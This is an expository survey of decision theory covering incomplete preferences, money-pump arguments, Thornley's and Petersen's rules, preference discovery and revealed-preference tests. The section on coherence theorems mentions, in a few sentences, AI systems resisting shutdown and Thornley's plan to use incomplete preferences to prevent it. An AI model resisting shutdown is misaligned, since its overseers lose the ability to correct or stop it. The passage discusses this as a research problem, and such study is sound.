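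These rules are appealing because they give guarantees without requiring probabilities. If the software recommends Q from P, Q and R, it can tell the user that no available option is more than 4 units better, whichever candidate is right. Regan and Boutilier contrast this with Bayesian methods, which average over possible utilities and don't provide such a bound. The software can also use the bound to decide when to stop asking questions. *UCP-Networks* (2013) stresses that questions burden the user, and describes minimax regret as reasonable when there is no information about how likely the different utility functions are. But researchers in the same programme were already exploring how to use probabilities to guide the questions.

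A violation of WARP matters little if the software makes a single recommendation from a fixed menu, because the user never sees what it would have recommended from a different menu. It matters more if someone uses the same software repeatedly while the menu changes. A shop that recommended Q from P, Q and R would switch to P when R sold out, even though it had learned nothing new about the customer.

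Minimax regret methods provide bounds on the quality of a recommendation, but *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) considers them unsuitable for the realistic elicitation tasks it studies.

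## Keeping a series of choices from ending badly

An agent can make a series of choices, each permissible on its own, and still end up with something it knows is worse than what it started with. Suppose an agent has X+, which it prefers to X, and it can't compare Y with either. A trader offers it Y for X+ and, if it accepts, then offers it X for Y. The agent doesn't know that either offer is worse than what it would give up, so if it considers one offer at a time, it may accept both and end up with X when it could have kept X+.

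This is the standard money pump for missing comparisons. Ruth Chang suggested it in 1997, according to *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. An agent that tossed a fair coin at each offer would end up with X a quarter of the time. Losses can also grow. Suppose each trade costs a dollar, and a dollar is never enough to settle the comparison between X and Y. After 100 trades, the agent could have its original item and $100 less.

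Cyclic preferences lead to a more reliable pump. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a new professor who prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges $20 for each switch, so after three switches the professor has the original contract and $60 less. Gustafsson calls a pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to take every step. The pump with X+, Y and X is not forcing, because the agent has no preference for either trade. He adds that it would make a poor swindle, since the agent might stop at Y, and the trader would then only have exchanged Y for X+.

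The agent ends up with X, which is worse than X+, because when it compares Y with X, it doesn't consider that it gave up X+ to get Y. An observer who tested only for WARP would not detect this. The agent took Y over X+ and then X over Y, and the ranking X, Y, X+ fits both choices. The record is rationalizable but not faithful, because that ranking puts X above X+.

### Three ways to avoid the loss

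The agent could follow a fixed completion. Three completions have no ties, listed here from best to worst option: X+, X, Y; X+, Y, X; and Y, X+, X. An agent that follows either of the first two refuses Y and keeps X+. An agent that follows Y, X+, X accepts Y and then refuses X.

An agent using a completion also has to look ahead. Suppose it starts with X, and will be offered X+ only if it first accepts Y. If its completion ranks X+ first, X second and Y third, and it applies that ranking to one offer at a time, it will refuse Y and miss X+. It should instead apply the ranking to the outcomes it could end up with, and accept Y to get X+. Its record should list those outcomes as the menu, because otherwise accepting Y would look like a preference for Y over X. Its choices, recorded this way, satisfy WARP, and its final outcome is never dominated.

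The agent could instead make a plan before the first offer and keep to it. In the original pump, it can refuse Y and end up with X+, accept Y and refuse X to end up with Y, or accept both and end up with X. It rules out accepting both and carries out one of the other two plans. An agent with cyclic preferences may have to refuse a trade it prefers to keep to such a plan. An agent that merely can't compare X and Y never has to, because it doesn't prefer X to Y.

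The plan protects the agent only within one series of choices, and only against offers it foresaw. If the agent plans for Y in one series and then keeps X+ in the next when Y is the only alternative, it violates WARP. To avoid this, it must remember its choices from one series to the next.

Thornley proposes a rule that doesn't require a plan, under which the agent never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading X+ for Y, the agent can't accept X. It has to remember the options it has turned down, though it can forget any that are worse than another it has turned down.

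Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to go against a strict preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its later choices and take them into account. Suppose it can take K now, or wait and choose between L and M. It will wait only if at least one of L and M is not worse than K. If L is worse than K, the rule requires it to take M. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred L to M. But then M would also be worse than K, and the agent would not have waited.

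An agent can't always follow the rule if it doesn't know what options it will have later. It might leave flat A for B, unexpectedly lose B, and find that only C is available. Thornley argues that when an agent doesn't know what offers are coming, a loss doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong with its preferences.

Agents that follow the rule can still violate WARP. For example, an agent could move from A to D, move back to A, and then refuse B. Even a ranking with ties can't produce these choices. Moving in both directions would require a tie between A and D, and since B is better than D, B would also be better than A, so the agent would have to accept it. Despite the violation, the agent in the example ends up with A, which is undominated.

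The rule can also fail to prevent a loss if everything the agent takes along the way matters, not just what it has at the end. Suppose the agent rents for a year at a time. In the first year it can have B or C and takes C. In the second it can have A or B and takes B. The rule allows this because the agent had not yet turned down A when it took C. But the agent could have spent the first year in B and the second in A, which is better if the order doesn't matter. If the menus had come in the opposite order, the rule would have prevented the loss. To avoid such losses in general, the agent has to compare whole sequences of choices or follow one completion throughout.

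| Way of choosing | What the agent must remember | Can its final outcome be dominated? | Does its record satisfy WARP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One offer at a time, with arbitrary picks | Nothing | Yes | Not always |
| Fixed completion, looking ahead | The completion | No | Yes |
| Separate plan for each series | The plan, until the series ends | Not if it foresaw the offers | Not always across series |
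| Thornley's rule | Options it has turned down | Not by anything it has turned down | Not always |

### Whether past offers should matter

Gustafsson rejects the idea that an agent should refuse X because it once gave up X+. By the time it chooses between Y and X, it can no longer have X+, so he treats the loss of X+ as a sunk cost. He relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. On this view, the agent may take X at the second offer, so the mistake must be giving up X+ at the first offer.

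He concludes that agents should be cautious about moving on. Roughly, an agent shouldn't pass up an option if doing so might lead to something worse and couldn't lead to anything it prefers. This caution blocks the original pump, but Gustafsson builds another pump that exploits it. Let X− and Y− be slightly worse versions of X and Y, and suppose the agent can't compare any version of X, including X+, with any version of Y. It starts with X+ and can accept at most one of four offers, which come in this order:

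1. Swap X+ for X.
2. Swap X+ for X−.
3. Swap X+ for Y.
4. Swap X+ for Y−.

At the fourth offer, the agent might keep X+ or take Y−. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with Y−, which is worse than Y, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to Y. So it would accept Y. The second offer is therefore a choice between X− and Y, and the agent might take either. Refusing the first offer could then leave it with X−, which is worse than X, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to X. So it accepts X, although it could have kept X+ by refusing all four offers. If rationality requires this caution, the pump is forcing.

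An agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids the bad outcome. It knows that if it refuses Y, it won't later take Y−, and if it refuses X, it won't later take X−, so it can refuse the first offer without risking anything worse than X. Gustafsson's argument depends on excluding this use of memory. He considers an agent that is certain it would break the deadlock between Y and X in favour of Y, and so thinks it can safely give up X+. He replies that this certainty would block his argument only if departing from the tie-breaking rule were irrational, and separability implies that it isn't.

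Separability is most convincing when a sunk cost would lead someone to act against their present preferences, as when they finish a bad meal because they paid for it. Here the agent has no preference between Y and X, so it has to pick some other way, and using its memory is no less reasonable than tossing a coin. Even if separability shows that taking X would not be irrational, it doesn't show that the agent will take X.

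That is enough for Thornley, who mainly wants to predict what capable artificial agents will do. Gustafsson argues for requirements of rationality, so he could accept that an agent might protect itself with the rule and still hold that the agent's incomplete preferences are irrational.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Researchers in AI safety often argue that capable agents will maximize expected utility, because other agents can be exploited or waste their resources. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a recent version of this argument. An agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade around a cycle, so competition may favour agents that behave as if they were maximizing something. Supporters cite what they call coherence theorems. The dispute is about whether an agent can also be exploited when its preferences contain no cycle but it cannot compare some options.

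In *Why Subagents?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that incomplete preferences don't have to make a series of choices end badly. He imagined an agent that, given pepperoni and mushroom pizza, prefers whichever it already has. One can model this agent as a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and either can veto a trade. No single utility function describes the committee, but it never trades for something both members like less.

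Wentworth showed that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. For X+, X and Y, it needs two members, one who ranks them X+, X, Y and one who ranks them Y, X+, X. They agree only that X+ is better than X. The committee refuses to trade X+ for Y, which blocks the pump. Wentworth saw financial markets as committees of this kind, because traders never spontaneously redistribute their wealth among themselves.

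Thornley went further in 2023 and argued that the theorems usually cited don't show that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Their theorem doesn't establish what happens to agents whose preferences violate these conditions. Savage's theorem has the same limitation. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments, which describe bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

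Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap, but Thornley points out that they make assumptions that may not hold for an agent, such as that it won't follow his rule. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so if his argument for completeness fails, the others don't apply to agents with incomplete preferences. There are separate reasons to doubt that such agents should satisfy independence. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that, if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, independence conflicts with the plausible principle that an agent who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

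Wentworth still defends a version of the coherence argument. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) presents a theorem for a simple setting in which every action has a deterministic result and values concern the state at some final time.

### Contracts that complete preferences

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reconstructs conversations in which Wentworth defended his earlier claims, but he has since changed his mind about committees. In 2023, he and David Lorell argued that a committee whose members have vetoes can avoid losses but still miss gains. If it has X, it refuses to trade X for Y, even if it could later trade Y for X+, a better version of X. They claimed that the members would therefore agree to give up some of their vetoes.

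Suppose the committee starts with X half the time and Y half the time. It can then trade X for Y, or Y for X+. The first member vetoes the first trade and the second member vetoes the second, so the committee always keeps what it has. If both give up these vetoes, it ends with Y half the time and X+ half the time. Both members are better off, because the chance of Y is unchanged and X+ has replaced X.

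If the committee starts with Y three quarters of the time, giving up both vetoes would reduce the chance of Y to a quarter, and the second member might object. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. The first member gives up its veto for certain, and the second gives up its veto with probability 1/3. The chance of Y stays at three quarters, and X+ again replaces X. After the draw, the committee either ranks X+ above Y and Y above X, or has no preference between X+ and Y but ranks both above X. A utility function can represent its preferences in either case. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them.

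The argument assumes that the members agree about how likely each offer is. It also assumes that the committee doesn't look ahead when it votes, although its members look ahead when they sign the contract. Thornley replied that the veto, not the missing comparison, causes the loss. An agent that compares whole sequences of trades would accept Y on the way to X+ without a contract.

Wentworth objected that agents rarely know what offers are coming. Thornley answered that they can treat future offers as a lottery. If accepting Y gives the agent an even chance of later getting X+, it has to compare X with a lottery between X+ and Y. It may be unable to compare these, and then refusing Y isn't a mistake by its own preferences. This answer is less convincing if one thinks the agent should accept any gamble that might turn out better than X and can't turn out worse. Since the agent doesn't consider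 Y worse than X, that principle would require it to accept Y.

### Petersen's result

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proves that an agent can avoid both kinds of failure without completing its preferences. The agent is invulnerable, meaning that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. At each point, it considers the plans it can still carry out and applies two tests:

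1. It rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan, and any plan that is exactly as good as one it has ruled out.
2. It then rules out any plan that was worse than an alternative at an earlier point.

The first test is Strong Maximality, a rule Bradley proposed for agents whose preferences are Suzumura consistent. If an agent prefers X+ to X and is indifferent between X and Z, the rule makes it reject Z when all three are available, even if it can't compare Z with X+. The second test blocks the pump. After trading X+ for Y, the agent can't compare X with Y, but the test rules out switching to X because the agent could have kept X+, which it prefers to X.

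Petersen shows that an agent that applies both tests at every offer can reach every outcome that passes the first test at the start, and no others. This also holds when chance affects which offers arrive, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards from the last offer doesn't need that condition but still needs the second test. Strong Maximality alone can fail, because reasoning backwards compares only the options still available at each step. These results assume that the agent's preferences don't change.

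### Whether the agent ends up acting on a ranking anyway

An agent that keeps using its past choices to settle new ones may eventually act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. An agent that wants a rationalizable record might welcome it, but it would be a serious problem for Thornley, who hopes to use missing comparisons to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown.

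Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs when the agent foresees all its possible choices. The agent picks one of several acceptable plans, and its later choices only carry out that plan. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water. If offered the same choice again, it might walk to the water.

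Wentworth objected that an agent following a single plan from the start behaves from then on as though its preferences were complete, and that behaviour is what matters for purposes such as shutdown. In his view, Petersen has only moved the trammelling to the beginning. The objection has force against an agent that makes one plan for its whole existence, but less against one that makes a new plan for each series of choices, because that agent's choices need not fit any one ranking.

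Unforeseen offers can cause trammelling even on Petersen's definition. If the agent trades X+ for Y without knowing that it will later be offered X, it will reliably keep Y when offered X to avoid a bad outcome, although it can't compare the two. But Petersen proves a limit on this for options that can be sorted into groups, where the agent can compare any two options within a group and none across groups. The choice between the best options of each group then always stays open, however many offers the agent has had. For the flats, the groups are A and C, and B and D, so the agent never has to settle whether it prefers A to B.

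Many preferences don't divide up in this way. Wentworth's pizza committee prefers a pizza with both toppings to one with either topping alone, but can't compare pepperoni with mushroom. Pepperoni and mushroom would each have to be in the same group as the pizza with both toppings, but they can't be in the same group as each other. Petersen also shows, without requiring groups, that choice stays open between options the agent can't compare, provided that it prefers no other possible option to any of them. This result doesn't cover pepperoni and mushroom, because the committee prefers the pizza with both toppings to either one.

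An agent whose behaviour fits a ranking may not have that ranking. If it ends up with Y after the two offers, its behaviour fits the ranking Y over X+ over X, but it could have kept X+ without going against any preference. One could test whether it prefers Y to X+ by seeing whether it takes opportunities to make Y more likely and X+ less likely. Thornley suggests that an agent with this preference would take them, while an agent following a rule for picking between options it can't compare would not. But such a rule could also cover lotteries, so the test would not be conclusive.

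### If the agent has a ranking it doesn't know

Most of this dispute concerns agents with incomplete preferences. For an agent that only partly knows its own preferences, avoiding X is not enough, because one of X+ and Y is better than the other. All three remedies guarantee that the agent won't end up with X, but they allow it to end up with either X+ or Y. If the three completions are equally likely to be its true ranking, X+ has a 2/3 chance of being the best option and Y has a 1/3 chance.

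Y may even be the worst of the three options. If the true ranking, from best to worst, is X+, X, Y, an agent that accepts both trades ends up with X, which is better than stopping at Y. Once the agent has given up X+, it can improve its position only by taking X, but Thornley's rule forbids this. An agent with no further preference between X and Y would lose nothing by following the rule here.

Wentworth distinguishes an unknown preference from a real preference for staying in one's current state. A committee that keeps whatever pizza it has may not want a different one, but an agent that doesn't know its own ranking may be keeping an option it ranks below another.

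The case for Wentworth and Lorell's contracts is stronger when the committee members represent rankings the agent might have. Replacing a chance of X with an equal chance of X+ is an improvement under every one of these rankings, so the agent knows it wants the replacement even if it doesn't know which ranking is its own.

An agent that weighs its candidate utility functions on a fixed scale doesn't need to remember past offers to avoid the pump. It always values X+ above X, so if it gives up X+ for Y, it must value Y above X. It will then refuse to trade Y for X, as long as its probabilities and scale stay the same between offers.

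## Choosing while still learning what one prefers

An agent that learns about its preferences may have to change how it chooses. Suppose it must choose between A and B today and again tomorrow, and doesn't yet know which it prefers. It takes A today. Overnight it learns that it prefers B, so it takes B tomorrow. Each choice made sense at the time, but the two together are not rationalizable, because no ranking puts A above B and B above A.

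### Why no rule can prevent this

Ideally, the agent would follow a rule that meets three conditions:

1. It takes one of the options whenever it has to choose.
2. It never takes an option when it knows that another one on the menu is better.
3. Its record fits a single ranking, whatever its true ranking turns out to be.

No rule meets all three conditions if the agent has a strict preference between A and B and discovers it only after the first choice. The first condition requires the agent to take one of them today. Suppose it takes A, not knowing whether B is better. If B is better, the agent will know this tomorrow, and the second condition will require it to take B. The record will then contain A over B and B over A, which violates the third condition. The same argument applies with the options swapped if the agent takes B today. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because the coin may also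 select the worse option.

The agent's choices can become inconsistent even if no menu repeats. Suppose the agent with the four flats chooses B over A before it knows which it prefers, then learns that its true ranking is A, C, B, D. It will then choose A over C and C over B, which forms a cycle with its earlier choice of B over A. A fixed completion keeps the agent's choices consistent only as long as what the agent learns agrees with that completion.

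The argument works only if the agent has a preference to discover. An agent with incomplete preferences can meet all three conditions by remembering and repeating its first choice, because it never learns that the other option was better.

### Waiting to find out

An agent that can wait doesn't have to choose before it knows what it prefers. In *How vague can one be?*, Manzini and Mariotti (2004) let an agent choosing between A and B keep its options open instead. They assume that an agent that does so can't compare A with B. Danan makes the same assumption in describing an agent that learns its preferences first and acts afterwards.

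Manzini and Mariotti's main condition is that if a is better than b, and c is better than d, then keeping a and c open is better than keeping b and d open. The agent with the flats therefore prefers keeping A and B open to keeping C and D open. The condition also rules out cycles. If an agent preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, the first two preferences would make keeping a and b open better than keeping b and c open. Applying the condition again to this result and the third preference would make keeping all three open better than keeping the same three open, which is impossible.

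But waiting can also make the agent's record of choices inconsistent. Suppose the agent can choose A, choose B or wait, and waiting is slightly inconvenient. It doesn't yet know which option it prefers, so it waits. After learning that it prefers B, it faces the same menu again and chooses B, since it has no more reason to wait. It has now chosen waiting over B and later B over waiting. Waiting keeps the record consistent only if the agent never gets the option to wait again, or if the record leaves out waiting.

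Waiting isn't always attractive either. In an example from Manzini and Mariotti, a man planning a first date can't decide between a cheap bar and an expensive restaurant. One cinema is near both, so he could decide after the film, but he might rather decide beforehand than worry about it during the film. Arlegi and colleagues go further and model an agent that prefers having only x or only y available to having both available, because it can't compare them and finds the comparison painful. They mention the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner at Auschwitz has to choose which of her two children will live.

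*Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* shows that, under standard conditions, even the slightest indecisiveness makes an agent that always leaves its options open when in doubt favour larger menus everywhere. An indecisive agent that follows this rule could not, for example, prefer a smaller menu to avoid temptation.

### Judging choices by what the agent knew

One could instead divide the agent's record at each discovery. Between discoveries, the agent follows one completion of what it knows, so each part is rationalizable and faithful to its knowledge at the time. The agent with the flats has four open pairs, so it can make at most four discoveries, and its record would have at most five parts.

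When a discovery contradicts the completion, the agent needs a new completion. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) studies how to make such changes without giving up more than necessary. Suppose the completion ranks X above Y and Y above Z, and the agent learns that it prefers Z to X. It can keep either of the old comparisons, but not both. Haret and Wallner resolve such conflicts by giving some old comparisons priority over others. An obvious choice for an agent following a completion is to give the comparisons it knew priority over those it filled in. If it knew that it preferred X to Y and had only filled in Y over Z, its new completion should be Z, X, Y.

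Restarting the consistency test each time the agent learns something makes the test easy to pass. If the agent learns something after every choice, each part of the record contains a single choice, and a single choice always fits some ranking.

One can also keep the whole record but treat "taking A in ignorance" and "taking A while knowing that B is better" as different options. This resembles the redescription of Erna's last apple, and it can likewise excuse too much. The agent always knows something today that it didn't know yesterday, so one could explain away any reversal. To prevent this, one can allow a change of choice only after the agent learns something relevant. An agent that learns only how it ranks C and D has no excuse for switching from A to B. Applying this requirement takes evidence of what the agent learned as well as what it chose.

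### What trying an unknown option is worth

The agent could also keep its record consistent by repeating its first pick, even after learning that the other option is better, but this can lower its total utility. Suppose the agent will choose between A and B every day for ten days. It knows that B gives it 5 units of utility a day. It has never tried A, which gives either 9 a day, with probability 0.4, or 2 a day. The agent will learn which after one day with A.

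| Plan | Total if A gives 9 | Total if A gives 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B every day | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A every day | 90 | 20 | 48 |
| A once, then the better option | 90 | 47 | 64.2 |

On the first day, A has an expected value of only 4.8, so an agent that considered one day at a time would take B every day and never learn what A was like. An agent that tries A on the first day gets 0.2 less on average than it would from B. On each of the other nine days, it gets 9 with probability 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.6, an average of 6.6 instead of 5.

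The agent has a 60% chance of disliking A and switching to B, which would leave a record of choices that no ranking fits. The only plans certain to leave a consistent record are to take A every day or B every day, so an agent that insists on consistency loses at least 14.2 on average. An agent that had to keep to its first pick would choose B and could not discover that it preferred A.

The agent should also try A immediately, since each day of delay loses it 1.6 on average. Trying A on the last day would be too late for the agent to use what it learned. If the agent had known A's value from the start, it would have averaged 66, so a single trial provides most of the benefit of full knowledge.

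An agent that tries A loses 3 if it dislikes A and gains 40 if it likes it, so trying A is worthwhile only if the chance of liking it is at least 3/43, or about 7%. If the chance is 5%, an agent that maximizes expected utility takes B every day. One in twenty such agents would have preferred A, but the mistake can't be detected from their choices, which are consistent. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017), using a general model in *Preference Discovery*, similarly conclude that because sampling has an opportunity cost, people never learn their preferences for some goods, and that impatient people are less likely to learn them. An agent that judged plans by their worst result would not try A, however likely it was to enjoy it, because trying A could yield only 47, while taking B every day yields 50.

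### Planning for each possible discovery

The agent that tries A can be consistent in a different sense. Before the first day, it can plan to take A once, then keep taking it if it gives 9 or switch to B if it gives 2. Its choice between plans fits a ranking by expected utility, which puts this plan first, taking B every day second, and taking A every day third.

The agent also has no reason to abandon the plan later. Nine days of B are worth 45. Nine more days of A are worth 18 if A gives 2 a day, so the agent switches, and 81 if A gives 9, so it stays. Either way, the remaining choices fit the agent's true ranking. The plan is therefore consistent, even though the daily choices contradict each other when the agent switches.

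A reasonable standard for an agent that expects to learn what it prefers has two parts. After any possible discovery, the agent's choices should fit a ranking consistent with what it learned. Its reasons for its first choice should also take those later choices into account. A plan to alternate between A and B after finding that A gives 2 would fail this standard.

An observer sees only the part of the plan that the agent carries out. If the record shows A once and then B nine times, the agent may have planned the switch or made it for no reason. Asking the agent to compare plans would provide more evidence. But Piermont and Teper (2019) show in *Plans of Action* that when each action in a plan can depend on the results of earlier ones, an agent's ranking of plans reveals only the margins of its beliefs, such as how likely each action is to turn out well. It doesn't reveal how the agent thinks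 the results of different actions are related.

### Adaptive utility

In the 1970s, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot proposed adaptive utility, a theory of choice for agents that learn their own utility functions. Houlding's *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (2008) develops its foundations. The agent's utility depends on an unknown "state of mind". The agent values each option by averaging its expected utility over the possible states of mind (Boutilier's "expected expected utility"), and updates the probabilities of those states after each experience using Bayes' rule.

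Suppose one day with A is only a rough guide to how much the agent likes A. If A gives 9 a day on average, 20% of days with it are disappointing, and if A gives 2 on average, 80% are. After one disappointing day, the probability that A gives 9 on average falls from 40% to about 14%, and the expected value of A falls from 4.8 to 3. After a good day, the probability rises to about 73% and the expected value to about 7.1. In both cases, the agent's estimate of its utility function changes, but the function itself stays the same.

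For a single decision, adaptive utility leads to the same choice as treating the average as the agent's known utility function. Over several decisions, the agent may choose differently when the same problem comes up again, and its best first choice may be one that is worth less at the time but teaches it more about its preferences. Houlding describes someone buying fruit at lunch who has often eaten apples but has never tasted a banana. Whether to try the banana depends partly on how many more lunches there will be.

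The theory inherits the problem of putting different utility functions on one scale. According to Houlding, Boutilier solved it by assuming that every candidate function has the same best and worst outcomes, and Houlding offers a method that doesn't need this strong assumption.

There is some evidence that people choose with learning in mind. Houlding describes a study by Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households over three years. A model in which buyers considered what they would learn from a purchase fitted the data slightly better than one in which they considered only its immediate value.

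### Preferring to keep options open

An agent that expects to learn more about its preferences may reveal this through the menus it chooses for later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies agents for which adding options never makes a menu worse, and which may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. He shows that such agents choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

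In a common version of this model, the value of a menu M is

V(M) = Σ P(u) max u(x), summed over the candidate utility functions u, with the maximum taken over the options x in M.

If the agent in the ten-day example will learn the value of A before tomorrow's choice, tomorrow's menu is worth 4.8 if it contains only A, 5 if it contains only B, and 6.6 if it contains both. The agent would give up as much as 1.6 to add A to a menu of B.

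Choices between menus don't always reveal which rankings the agent has in mind. Piermont, Takeoka and Teper (2016), in *Learning the Krepsian State*, repeat an example in which an agent simply prefers menus with more options. The agent would choose this way if it considered the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b equally likely, and also if it considered the three reverse rankings equally likely.

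Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solve this problem by including lotteries on the menus, which makes the set of possible future preferences essentially unique. Piermont and colleagues use sequences of options instead. Suppose every sequence on a menu has a or b first, a or c second, and b or c third, and all the sequences are identical after that. An agent that ranks a above c and c above b will like the sequence a, a, c best. If adding that sequence makes the menu more valuable to the agent, the agent must consider this ranking possible.

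An agent can also be wrong about what it might learn. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) consider an agent's choices between menus together with its later choices from them. They identify when the agent correctly anticipated its later choices and when it completely overlooked some of the tastes it later had.

### Learning by trying

In Kreps's model, the agent learns the same things whatever it does, but in Cooke's, what it learns depends on which options it tries. The agent learns an option's utility by trying it, then uses this knowledge to choose from a later menu. The value of its plan is the expected utility of the first option plus δ times the expected utility of the best later choice given what it will have learned, where δ is the weight of the later choice. In the ten-day example, δ = 9 because the agent repeats the later choice for nine days.

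In Cooke's example, a commuter has never tried Uber, and her desire for flexibility depends on what she tries today. If she takes the bus, she learns nothing and is willing to commit to the bus for tomorrow. If she takes an Uber, she wants to keep both options for tomorrow. Trying Lyft, a similar service, could have the same effect if she thinks her tastes for Lyft and Uber are related.

The most informative option isn't always the one the agent expects to enjoy most. In another of Cooke's examples, a renter can choose a 500-square-foot apartment for $900 a month or a 900-square-foot one for $2,500. The renter has two equally likely utility functions. The small apartment has a utility of 0.56 under both, so the renter learns nothing by living there. The large one has a utility of 0.36 or 0.6, an average of 0.48. Renting the large one first lowers expected utility by 0.08 in that period, but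 knowing which apartment is better raises it by 0.02 in each later period, so it is worthwhile only if more than four periods follow.

Cooke uses this kind of behaviour to detect uncertainty about tastes. Suppose an agent prefers a to b when today's choice can't affect tomorrow's, but takes b when it will choose between them again. In this model, some of its candidate functions must rank a above b and others b above a. An uncertain agent may still not try b if that means giving up too much. However, an observer can detect any uncertainty about an option by having the agent choose between it and the right sure amount. The agent in the ten-day example would experiment with A if B gave a sure amount between 4.8 and about 8.1 a day. The lower limit is A's expected utility, and Cooke proves that this holds in general.

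Piermont and colleagues assume that the agent learns less from each trial. It discovers how it ranks two options only after trying both, or after trying others that settle the question indirectly. For example, an agent might think that its ranking of two laptops and two phones is one of these:

- Mac, PC, iPhone, Android
- Mac, PC, Android, iPhone
- PC, Mac, Android, iPhone

If the agent tries both laptops and prefers the PC, it can conclude that it prefers the Android phone. If it prefers the Mac, it still doesn't know which phone it likes better.

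Neither model covers everything an agent might learn. Cooke's main conditions exclude learning by introspection, so under them an agent could not work out which of two flats it prefers by thinking about them overnight.

### Discovering a preference and changing one

In these models of learning by trying, the agent's ranking stays the same while its knowledge grows. But preferences can also change. Someone who enjoyed A on the first day and then tired of it could leave the same record as someone who never liked it, choosing A once and then B nine times. The first choice was a mistake if the ranking was fixed, but if the ranking changed, the choices could all have been right when the agent made them. An agent with incomplete preferences might also have formed its first preference between the two by trying A.

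Cyert and DeGroot thought that learning could help explain passing fashions, because consumers abandon products after revising their beliefs about how much they like them. Houlding thinks that fashions more often reflect changes in what people actually like. Cyert and DeGroot also describe a house seller who no longer wants to sell at the asking price once someone offers it. Houlding is sceptical of this example too, because the seller would have to learn about their own preferences merely from receiving the offer.

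A longer record of choices can sometimes rule out one kind of learning as an explanation for an agent's switches. *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice* (Kraus and Sagi, 1999) shows that if an agent is consistent over time in the paper's sense, its range of possible tastes never grows. Piermont and colleagues likewise assume that once an agent has tried two options, its preference between them is settled. If the agent tries A, switches to B and later returns to A, this kind of learning can't explain both switches, though a misleading first experience or boredom could.

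In *Learning by consuming in the lab* (Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues, 2026), subjects chose repeatedly between musical styles. The researchers recorded the subjects' satisfaction after each choice and fitted models that included both learning and satiation. Subjects explored more at first when the styles were unfamiliar, as one would expect if they were learning. But they kept exploring throughout the experiment even when all the styles were familiar, so switching alone is weak evidence that someone is discovering a preference.

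Choices between future menus don't distinguish the two explanations either. In *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, agents whose taste for immediate consumption varies over time also prefer larger menus. A better test is to ask the agent to commit in advance. If it is only discovering a fixed preference, a commitment to A tomorrow is worth 4.8 on average whether or not it takes A today. If taking A today would make the agent like it more or less tomorrow, the value of the commitment depends on today's choice. Cooke's model assumes there are no such effects. The test fails if the agent doesn't foresee the change, because it can't account for it when it commits.

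An agent that expects only to discover its preferences has good reason to leave decisions to its later self, which will know more about the same ranking. But if its preferences change, its later self might use that freedom to choose something the agent now considers worse. Houlding describes a policy proposed by Hans Witsenhausen, under which the agent acts as if its present preferences will last and reconsiders them at each new decision. The agent doesn't have to predict how its preferences will change, but it may make early commitments that are hard to reverse.

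## Testing whether a record of choices fits a ranking

An observer can test whether an agent's choices fit a ranking from the choices alone, whatever rule the agent used to make them. Each choice from a menu places the chosen option above each of the others. A record with one choice per menu fits a ranking without ties exactly when these comparisons contain no cycle.

WARP rules out only direct reversals between two options, which is too weak for a partial record. The strong axiom of revealed preference, or SARP, rules out cycles of any length. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that only SARP excludes. An agent chooses x from a menu of x, y and z, then y from a menu of y, z and v, then v from a menu of x and v. These choices place x above y, y above v, and v above x.

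A full test has four steps:

1. List the comparisons that each choice reveals.
2. Follow chains of comparisons to see whether any of them form a cycle.
3. If there is a cycle, find the largest part of the record that fits a ranking.
4. Work out how well random choices from the same menus would do.

The last two steps matter because a cycle may come from a single slip, and because some records could hardly fail the test.

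### How far a record is from fitting a ranking

The Houtman-Maks score is the smallest number of choices one has to remove before the rest fit a ranking. In an example from Costa-Gomes and colleagues, an agent takes x over y, z over x, and z over y, but takes y when all three are available. The ranking z, x, y fits the choices from pairs, so only the last choice has to be removed and the score is 1. A related measure, the Swaps index, counts how many available options the ranking puts above the chosen one. Here z and x both rank above y, so the index is 2.

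With few options, one can find the Houtman-Maks score by trying every ranking, counting the choices that differ from each, and taking the smallest count. This is easy for five options, which have only 120 rankings without ties, but larger problems need faster methods.

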